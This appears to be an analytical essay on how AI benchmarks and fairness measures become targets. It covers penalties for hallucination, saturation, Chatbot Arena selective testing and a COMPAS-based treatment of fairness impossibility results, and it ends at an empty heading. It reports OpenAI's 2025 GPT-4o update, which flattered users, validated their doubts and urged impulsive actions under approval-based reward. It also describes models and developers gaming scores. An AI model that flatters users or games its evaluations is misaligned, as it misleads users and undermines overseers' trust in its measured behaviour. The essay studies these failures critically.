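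Their 2026 paper tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on four leading models from different companies. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who cared about accuracy rankings would have a reason not to adopt the method. This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of today's hallucination it causes, because the experiment used finished models rather than training the same model under different scoring rules. A model could also learn to be cautious when a question states a penalty for errors and keep guessing when it doesn't, and users rarely state one.

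*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) argues that a simple penalty ignores how a model divides its confidence. One model may split its confidence between a wrong answer and the right one, while another splits it between a wrong answer and "I don't know". The paper proposes a score based on the probabilities of all possible answers, but an outside tester can use it only if the developer reveals those probabilities.

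A model can also game a penalty for wrong answers by saying "I don't know" to every question. It would score 0 however large the penalty is, which beats the guessing model's −44, and it would never hallucinate. A penalised score therefore has to be read alongside accuracy.

The clearest change since 2025 is a new benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%, so a buyer's choice would depend on which ranking they saw. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, the company's widely used overall index now gives this benchmark's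 accuracy a weight of 10% and avoidance of hallucination 5%. The index has also dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine. But in their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues still found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks marked answers simply as right or wrong.

A published hallucination rate can depend on how answers are scored. *The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks* examined 3,950 answers by five models to TruthfulQA questions. The measured rate ranged from 8.9% to 31.3%, depending on how the researchers counted admissions of ignorance, refusals on policy grounds and answers that the AI judge found unclear.

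### User approval as a target

Some of the most influential scores come from users rather than benchmarks. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

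OpenAI trains the model on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

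OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. The update did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Those who had the update seemed to like it. Several expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

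The trial with users was a weak check because it had much the same error as the training signal. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a trial that measures approval. A second measure only helps if its errors are different, as they were for the expert testers' impressions. *Safetywashing* had also given some warning the year before, when it found that more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic.

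All of this comes from OpenAI, which calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so the thumbs-up signal may have mattered less than the story suggests. It is clearer that the checks failed, because OpenAI had positive results for a model that it withdrew within days.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to letting qualitative judgements about problems such as deception or unreliability block a release, even when the user trials look good. Testers' impressions are harder to optimise for than a count of thumbs-up clicks, but also harder for outsiders to check.

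## What happens to benchmarks and grading criteria after they become targets?

After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI made tests for sycophancy part of its release process. Those tests are now targets too, and they can become less useful over time in three ways. The best models' scores can bunch together too closely to tell the models apart, which researchers call saturation. The scores can become a worse measure of sycophancy, for example because models have learned the test questions. Graders can also change their standards, so that the same answer gets a different mark.

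Any of these changes can happen without the others. If every leading model scores 99% on a good test of first-aid advice, the test is saturated, but the scores may be perfectly accurate. If scores on another test range from 30% to 70% only because some developers trained on the questions, the test is useless even though it isn't saturated. Showing that each change has happened therefore requires different evidence.

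| Change | What would show it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The gaps between the top models are smaller than the measurement noise | High scores |
| A weaker link | Scores predict an independent measure of the property less well than they used to, or models do worse on new questions of equal difficulty | Rising scores |
| Changed standards | Graders mark the same answers again, without seeing their earlier marks, and the marks differ | A change in the average mark, since the answers may have changed |

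Even this evidence would not show that targeting was the cause. Researchers would also need a similar test that nobody had a reason to do well on. *EvalSafetyGap* likewise cautions that symptoms alone don't identify which of the Goodhart mechanisms caused them.

### Scores that bunch at the top

In February 2026, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. Their index compares the lead of the best model over the fifth-best with the noise in that lead. If the two models score s₁ and s₅ on a test with n questions, then

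noise = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / noise

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five are tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above, meaning the gap is less than about 0.6 times the noise.

By this standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, but that count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. To estimate sampling noise, Akhtar and colleagues divided by √n, where n is the number of questions, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. The usual formula divides by n. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test with 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. With √n, the index is about 0.8, which counts as high saturation. With n, it is practically zero, because a two-point lead over 10,000 questions is very unlikely to be luck. When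 the researchers tried n instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking by saturation hardly changed. The study's ranking is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated benchmarks.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. Saturation was high in 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index's formula includes the number of test items. Tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with open-ended answers.

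The study provides little evidence about whether targeting causes saturation. If targeting did cause saturation, we might expect more of it in the benchmarks that developers cite most often in their own reports, and Akhtar and colleagues found no such relationship. However, they mostly selected benchmarks that were already popular, so popularity varied little in their sample. Models also improve over time whether or not anyone targets a particular test.

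Scores can also bunch together well below 100%, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Sometimes this happens because the test is flawed. In SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions.

Comparing two models on a saturated test requires knowing the margin of error, which publications often omit. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

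### Twenty-seven tries at one leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53% of the time. The Arena measures user preference, not trustworthiness, but it provides unusually detailed evidence of what companies do when a score matters to them.

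*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Companies could test many versions at once and publish only the score of the one they chose. According to the paper's conference version, the model Meta made public on the leaderboard after these tests took second place. Simon Willison noted on his blog that this was not the model Meta released to the public.

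Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result even if the models are equally good, through the regressional mechanism described earlier. Suppose 27 models have the same true quality and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Any one score has a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard deviations too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 is that much too high is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard deviations above the true value. This inflation grows slowly with the number of models, from 0.56 standard deviations for two to 2.25 for fifty.

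To measure the noise in practice, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 equally good models would score about 21 points too high.

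LMArena disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly points out that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. But a company that can choose which score to publish can exploit that noise. LMArena estimates that doing so inflates the score by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would be about 10 points for 27 tests. The two sides' estimates of the effect of pure luck therefore differ by a factor of about two, and either could move a model up a few places.

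LMArena has a stronger case against the simulation in which private testing added 100 points. Singh and colleagues chose the spread of the simulated scores themselves, and their text reports inconsistent gains of 100 points for ten versions and 50 points for twenty.

LMArena also argues that the luck fades as new users vote, which is true, but it fades gradually. If a score pools all the votes, a model that got lucky in its first 2,000 votes still keeps half of that boost after another 2,000. LMArena promised that if a company tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

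Real versions also differ in quality, and LMArena considers it good that testing helps companies find their best one. Singh and colleagues found a larger difference when they submitted two different versions of another model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. But the best version by this test is the one voters like most, and voters may well have liked the sycophantic GPT-4o too.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only a few companies knew about private testing. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any company may submit as many versions as capacity allows. Both sides have a stake in the leaderboard, since most of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on it, and LMArena's reputation depends on it.

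### Training on the leaderboard's questions

Companies with models on the Arena also receive the prompts that users send those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data. One month's prompts can help a company prepare for the next month's, because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025.

To find out how much this data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of its training data came from the Arena. They used GPT-4o to judge each version's answers against Llama-3.1-8B's on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

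| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, stayed flat or fell slightly. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how the model would do with human voters on the real Arena. MMLU is also a poor comparison, because training on real users' questions could make a model better at answering such questions without teaching it new facts, and that would be a real improvement. To show that the model hadn't become more helpful, the researchers would have needed to test helpfulness with prompts and judges from another source. The experiment does show that data from a leaderboard can raise a related score substantially without making the model better in all areas.

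### A search for gaming across many benchmarks

If companies widely tuned their models to the benchmarks they advertise, models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested for this difference and found no statistically significant sign of it. Ho and colleagues work at the research organisation Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, which funded the study.

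Their method puts models and benchmarks on a common scale by assuming that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

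The test for gaming then works as follows:

1. Take benchmarks created in 2024 or later and divide them into 9 that at least one leading developer has reported in public and 10 that none has.
2. Estimate every model's capability twice, once from each group. One benchmark has to appear in both groups to keep the scales comparable, so repeat the process with each benchmark in that role.
3. Calculate how much more capable the models look on the reported benchmarks.
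4. Divide the benchmarks at random many times, and see how often chance alone produces a gap as large.

On average, models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. The leading models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals between two and three months of progress. Random divisions often produced gaps of that size, and the p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22.

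This is useful evidence against the idea that published scores mostly reflect gaming. If gaming had inflated the scores of models that advertise a benchmark by years' worth of progress, the test would probably have detected it. But it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Ho and colleagues don't report the test's statistical power, but one can estimate it roughly from the average p-value by assuming that the random gaps follow a normal distribution. By that estimate, the test would detect inflation four times out of five only if it were worth about six to eight months of progress, which is more than the gap between many rival models.

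The test also cannot detect gaming that raises every model's results equally. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the same scores, so the benchmark would look easier and the estimates of capability would not change. Ho and colleagues avoided collecting data on models that developers had heavily optimised for a particular benchmark. Their two groups are only roughly "targeted" and "not targeted", since a company may report a benchmark without training for it or train for one without reporting it.

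The result is consistent with the findings about Chatbot Arena. A gain of 10 or 20 points from choosing the luckiest version can change the order of closely ranked models and still be too small for a test across 19 benchmarks to detect.

### Graders who change their minds

Many trust measures depend on someone's judgement of whether an answer is harmful, biased or evasive. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave nine professional developers a tool for building automatic graders. The tool suggested criteria, such as a length limit or a certain tone, and the developers could edit these or write their own. They then marked a sample of a model's answers as good or bad, and the tool selected the automatic graders that agreed best with their marks.

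The developers needed criteria to grade answers, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Even those who graded some answers before writing any criteria kept refining the criteria afterwards, and some went back and changed earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*, and conclude that people can't completely settle their criteria before seeing the answers, because some criteria depend on what a model produces. For example, a developer might not think to forbid apologies until a model apologises in every reply.

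This complicates Meding and Hagendorff's advice to fix a measure in advance to protect against fairness hacking. A grader who keeps the original criteria may continue marking for the wrong thing, but one who revises them can no longer compare old marks with new ones. One solution is to revise the criteria on a trial batch, then keep them fixed and re-mark everything.

The study doesn't show that targeting changes graders' standards. It was small and qualitative, and nobody's pay or product launch depended on the marks. The drift may well have improved the criteria. Researchers could test for an effect of targeting by giving the same answers to graders who know that a release depends on the result and to graders who don't.

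Automatic graders can have the opposite problem, because their standards stay fixed while the answers change. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* reported such a case in one of the five benchmarks it compared, which uses an older model as its judge. That judge marked 97% of answers as unsafe, while the other four benchmarks' scoring methods marked between about 12% and 45% as unsafe on the same prompts. A judge that marks nearly every answer as unsafe can't distinguish careful models from careless ones, even if it worked well on earlier models' answers.

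To separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the grading, the researchers paired each benchmark's prompts with each benchmark's scoring method and tested all 25 combinations on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five methods scored that same answer, so differences between the methods could not come from chance variation in the answers.

The scoring method affected the measured rate of unsafe answers more than the prompts did. The rate typically varied by 15.5 percentage points (one standard deviation) between scoring methods when the prompts were held fixed, and by 9.9 points between sets of prompts when the scoring method was held fixed. But the scoring method had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive rather than conclusive. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under nearly every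 combination of prompts and scoring method, while one model in the middle, tuned for finance, moved by as much as nine places.

This experiment doesn't show an effect of targeting either, since it compared scoring methods at only one point in time. It does show how much freedom a developer has if a law requires a safety evaluation without saying how to score it. The developer could keep the same model and questions and change only the judge.

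### Hidden questions, rotation and retirement

The simplest way to stop models from learning a test is to hide the questions. This keeps the score tied to the property the test is meant to measure, but it doesn't prevent saturation, because models that improve will still end up tied at the top. That may be why Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although with only four private ones they were unlikely to detect one.

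Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that people work out what a secret measure rewards by watching who gets rewarded. Officials who are themselves judged by the results may also leak it. He therefore thinks secret measures work best if they are used once and then replaced, as school exams are. Even then, anyone who knows what kind of question usually comes up has an advantage.

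Random selection makes a set of hidden questions last longer. Suppose a regulator has 10,000 safety prompts and a model that handles 80% of them safely. If the regulator always uses the same 500 and they leak, the developer can train on them and score 100%. If it draws a new 500 at random each time, only about 5% of the next draw will have leaked, and the score will be one point too high. If each draw leaks, about 40% of the prompts will be known after ten rounds, and the score will be eight points too high. Random selection also adds noise to the score, in this case a standard deviation of about 1.8 points.

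The regulator could instead retire every prompt after use. It would then have to write 500 new ones per round, and a change in the score might only mean that the new prompts were harder. To check, it could give the new prompts to older models too. Chatbot Arena shows what can go wrong without this step. Its mix of prompts changes over time, and Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests. In a simulation with four models, they changed the mix of tasks and withdrew one model halfway through. The final ranking differed from the one they got when all four stayed to the end.

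Manheim also suggests randomising how much each part of a measure counts, or choosing the weights only after everyone has acted. Both make gaming less rewarding, but they also give people less guidance on what to improve and may seem unfair.

Rules can also limit how many versions a company tests. Singh and colleagues recommend that each company test at most three at a time and that the leaderboard publish every score. If the models are equally good, the best of three scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27.

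Akhtar and colleagues want designers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark, for example once the leading models are statistically indistinguishable. A buyer can no longer use a saturated safety test to tell which of five models is safest, but the test may still reveal a sixth that is clearly worse. It can remain a minimum requirement after it stops being useful for ranking, provided the questions haven't leaked.

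### How long today's benchmarks might last

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) rated 26 benchmarks on how well their designers guarded against problems. One of the five ratings in their project, BenchRisk, is for longevity. Experts estimated how severe each possible problem would be and how much each precaution would help. For example, they gave a severity of 0.8 to the problem that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like. They judged that refusing to run it on demand makes this problem 70% less likely, so a benchmark with that precaution earns 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56 points. The total is then converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

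| Benchmark | What it tests | Longevity score |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Safety | 75 |
| ARC-AGI, private version | Abstract puzzles | 52 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning tasks | 28 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 11 |
| ARC-AGI, public version | Abstract puzzles | 9 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 5 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0 |
| ETHICS | Moral norms | 0 |

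Three widely used trust benchmarks score zero, mainly because academic researchers publish their data so that others can repeat the work. Only the two highest scorers, AILuminate and ARC-AGI, keep their tests hidden. The organisation behind AILuminate wants companies to base business decisions on it, and the private version of ARC-AGI was used for prize competitions.

These scores reflect how many precautions a benchmark takes, not how long it will stay useful. McGregor and colleagues tried to check them against how quickly models had caught up with human performance on seven benchmarks, but concluded that the sample was far too small. Some of these researchers also helped create AILuminate, which ranked first. The low scores are still informative because they identify tests that developers could easily train on, whether or not any have.

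### What secrecy costs

Hiding a test from developers also hides it from critics. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, the researchers could swap prompts and scoring methods only because all five benchmarks had published both. The finding that a model can score 0.69 on R-Judge by calling everything unsafe also depends on knowing the formula and the share of unsafe records. If a private benchmark had a flaw like that, outsiders might never find out.

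Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe how the field of computer security came to distrust systems that depend on nobody knowing how they work. They accept that secrecy can make an attack harder when it is one protection among several. But relying mainly on secrecy gives a system's owners a false sense of security, because the flaws remain and fewer people are looking for them. The paper's argument is about AI transparency in general, but it applies well to benchmarks.

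Cryptographers publish the design of a system and keep only the key secret. A benchmark's developers could similarly publish the scoring formula, the rules for writing questions and some examples, and hide only the questions in current use. Independent auditors could inspect the hidden questions in confidence, and everyone else could see them once they were retired. This arrangement would have exposed R-Judge's formula at once, but a batch of badly written questions could still go unnoticed until after a regulator had used them to approve a model.

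## Can one system satisfy every fairness measure at once?

If two groups have different base rates, no useful model can exactly satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all at once. Hiding a test's questions can stop developers from learning them, but it doesn't resolve this conflict between measures. The conflict became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in US courts.

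### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the following two years. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The counts come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. A false positive here is someone whom COMPAS labelled higher risk but who had no new arrest in those two years. Unlike in the lending example, a positive prediction is bad for the person.

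| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, labelled higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, labelled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

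ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased, because among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get the higher-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Both sides could be right, because they calculated different rates from the same counts. ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had the label, while Northpointe measured how many of the people with the label reoffended.

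Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as higher risk. According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, counting only high scores made the disparity worse, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled higher risk.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these rates depend on one another. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write TPR, FPR and PPV for the true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value. Then

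true positives = TPR × p × N

false positives = FPR × (1 − p) × N

Since PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting the two counts into that ratio and rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the lending example, this works out as follows:

- Group A: 0.6/0.4 × 80/480 × 0.8 = 0.20
- Group B: 0.4/0.6 × 120/320 × 0.8 = 0.20

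The bank has equal error rates only because its predictive values differ. To make approvals in group B as reliable as those in group A, while still approving 80% of the repayers in each, it would have to cut group B's false positive rate to 8.9%. A future defaulter in group A would then be more than twice as likely to get a loan as one in group B.

If base rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive values. The formula allows an exception when a model has no false positives. For example, a very cautious bank could approve half of the repayers in each group and no defaulters. It would pass both tests but turn away many good customers. Few real models avoid false positives altogether.

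The formula also shows how much of the COMPAS gap the base rates explain. The odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal predictive values and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate would have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. It was 1.91 times as high, mainly because COMPAS caught 72% of the Black reoffenders and only 52% of the white ones. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* correctly reports that some imbalance was unavoidable, but that does not make every size of imbalance excusable.

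ProPublica also cited the likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR, which it described as independent of the base rate. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. But if two groups have equal predictive values, the group with the higher base rate must have the lower likelihood ratio. The difference in ratios was therefore largely a result of the same conflict, not separate evidence of bias.

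At least one measure has to differ between groups, and Chouldechova lists three options: unequal false negative rates, unequal false positive rates or unequal predictive values. The first can mean missing far more reoffenders in one group. COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, instead of 28%, to bring the false positive rate for Black defendants down to the white rate while matching the white predictive value. Chouldechova thinks unequal predictive values may be preferable, at least in some cases.

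### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They consider three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: in each group, of the people who get a score of, say, 0.7, 70% have the outcome.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
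- *Balance for the negative class*: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the available information allows perfect prediction.

The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

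(1 − p)x + py = p

With the base rates of the lending example, this gives one equation for each group:

0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6

0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have many solutions. For example, the bank could give everyone the base rate as their score, though that wouldn't help it predict who will repay. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as much as to algorithms.

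### Demographic parity conflicts with the others too

A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by

(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

For the bank, this is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points, the gap between 56% and 44%. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the bank approves defaulters as often as repayers. In the second case, its decisions contain no information about repayment. Weerts and colleagues state the same two exceptions.

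Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration, because calibrated scores average 0.6 in one group and 0.4 in the other. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) brings these results together. When base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of the three conditions below.

| Conditions | What follows if base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Equal score distributions overall, and equal distributions among people with the same outcome | The score contains no information about the outcome |
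| Equal distributions among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for a given score in both groups | Prediction is perfect |
| Equal distributions overall, and the same meaning for a given score in both groups | No score qualifies |

Whether fairness measures conflict depends on their exact definitions. Predictive parity covers only favourable decisions, so it is weaker than requiring every score to have the same meaning in every group. It can hold alongside demographic parity. For example, the bank could approve 320 repayers and 80 defaulters in each group. It would then approve 40% of each group, and 80% of its borrowers in each would repay. But it would turn away 47% of the repayers in group A and 20% of those in group B.

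Matsui Smola and Smola note that researchers studying educational and employment tests had already found similar conflicts by the 1970s.

### How close a model can get

The theorems are about exact equality, but few people would call a lender unfair because its error rates differ by half a percentage point. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, though in practice it matters how close "nearly" is.

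In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues allowed gaps of up to five percentage points in false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values. They searched five real datasets, on subjects such as school exams, loans and diabetes, for a selection of people that met all three limits without losing precision. They found such a selection in 29 of 32 cases.

The gap between base rates doesn't fully explain which cases failed. In data from a German exam in Ukraine, the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, and no selection worked. In US data on travel time, the gap was slightly larger, with base rates from 49% to 69% across racial groups, but selections of between 5% and 55% of the people worked. This may be because Chouldechova's formula depends on the odds, and the highest odds were 3.9 times the lowest in the exam data but only 2.4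 times in the travel data.

However, this shows only that suitable selections exist. The search could use people's true outcomes, which a lender doesn't know when it decides. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that makes such selections. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) offers one method that adjusts an existing model's error rates in each group to approximately meet demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together.

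The bank's current model isn't accurate enough to keep all three gaps within five points. Even if the groups' true and false positive rates each differed by the full five points to bring the predictive values closer, while still averaging 80% and 20%, the predictive values would be about eight points apart. A better model might approve 80% of repayers in each group but only 13% of defaulters in group A and 9% in group B. The predictive values would then be 90.2% and 85.6%, putting all three gaps within five points. But the impact ratio would fall from 0.786 to 0.70, because demographic parity isn't one of the three measures.

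A fixed tolerance can also hide large relative differences. False positive rates of 2% and 7% would pass, although the second is three and a half times the first.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why better prediction helps. Their result covers scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. For these scores,

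calibration gap + balance gap = mean squared error × difference in group share

Each gap is a weighted sum of differences between the groups. The last term is one group's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

Suppose the bank gives a score of 0.8 to everyone it approves, 80% of whom repay, and a score of 0.2 to everyone it rejects, 20% of whom repay. The mean squared error is 0.16. Group A makes up 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters, a difference of 0.2, so the calibration gap and the balance gap add up to 0.16 × 0.2, or 0.032. All of this is in the calibration gap, because the model satisfies equalized odds. If the bank calibrated its scores within each group without becoming more accurate, all of it would move to the balance gap. If the bank instead approved 90% of repayers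 and 10% of defaulters in each group, the total would fall to 0.018.

In experiments on standard datasets, Elzayn and Goldin found that many fairness methods largely exchange one kind of unfairness for another. A company that reports an improvement on one measure may therefore have made another worse. The sum of the gaps can also be small even when individual gaps are large, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

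### Whether the recorded base rates are right

The theorems hold for any data, but the data may be wrong. COMPAS's critics and defenders both relied on arrest records, which miss unsolved crimes. Chouldechova points out that US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

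Differences in how often police catch reoffenders could account for the whole gap in recorded base rates. If 60% of each group had really reoffended, and police had caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones, the recorded base rates would be 51% and 39%, as they are in Broward County. Nobody has shown that this happened. If it had, the true base rates would be equal and the theorem would not rule out a fair score, although nobody could recognise one from the arrest records alone.

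Ordinary mistakes can also affect some measures more than others. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that had raised the reoffending rate in ProPublica's dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. Predictive values depend on the base rate, so they were wrong too. The false positive and false negative rates hardly changed, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

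Decisions can also change base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows, in a theoretical model, that equal error rates and predictive parity can hold together if people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule. Chouldechova's formula implies that an imperfect model with some false positives can achieve this only if the base rates have become equal. This is a reason to study how a lender's rules affect repayment, but it doesn't help a lender whose applicant groups already have different chances of repaying.

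### Whether every measure is a requirement of fairness

A conflict between two measures is less troubling if fairness requires only one of them. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) describes a debate among philosophers over which measures fairness requires. Calibration within groups still has the strongest claim to being required, partly because error rates also depend on how risk is distributed in a population, which seems irrelevant to whether a model is fair.

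Suppose a bank knows every applicant's exact chance of repaying, which is either 90% or 30%, and lends only to those at 90%. If group A has 500 people at each level, the bank approves 75% of the people in group A who would repay. If group B has 200 people at 90% and 800 at 30%, the bank approves only 43% of the people in group B who would repay. The bank applied the same rule to everyone and made no error about anyone's chances, so a defender of calibration would say it treated both groups fairly. A person in group B who would repay might still object to having much worse odds of getting a loan than a similar person in group A.

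*Does calibration mean what they say it means* rejects the view that calibration deserves special status because it gives a score the same meaning for everyone. People belong to many groups at once, and a score that is calibrated for one set of groups may not be calibrated for another. COMPAS scores, for example, were roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 61.2% of the men rated high risk reoffended, compared with 47.5% of the women. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for both would have overestimated the risk from women.

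Matsui Smola and Smola go further and argue that no finite list of measures can certify that a model is fair. Each measure compares one feature of the two groups' data, so if the data differ at all, a comparison not on the list will reveal a difference, even when base rates are equal. The proof is sound, but it counts any difference between the groups as potential unfairness. If one group's applicants are older on average, most people would want to know whether age affects the decisions before calling anything unfair. Under certain assumptions, though, the largest difference that can remain hidden shrinks as well-chosen measures are added.

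### What this means for setting targets

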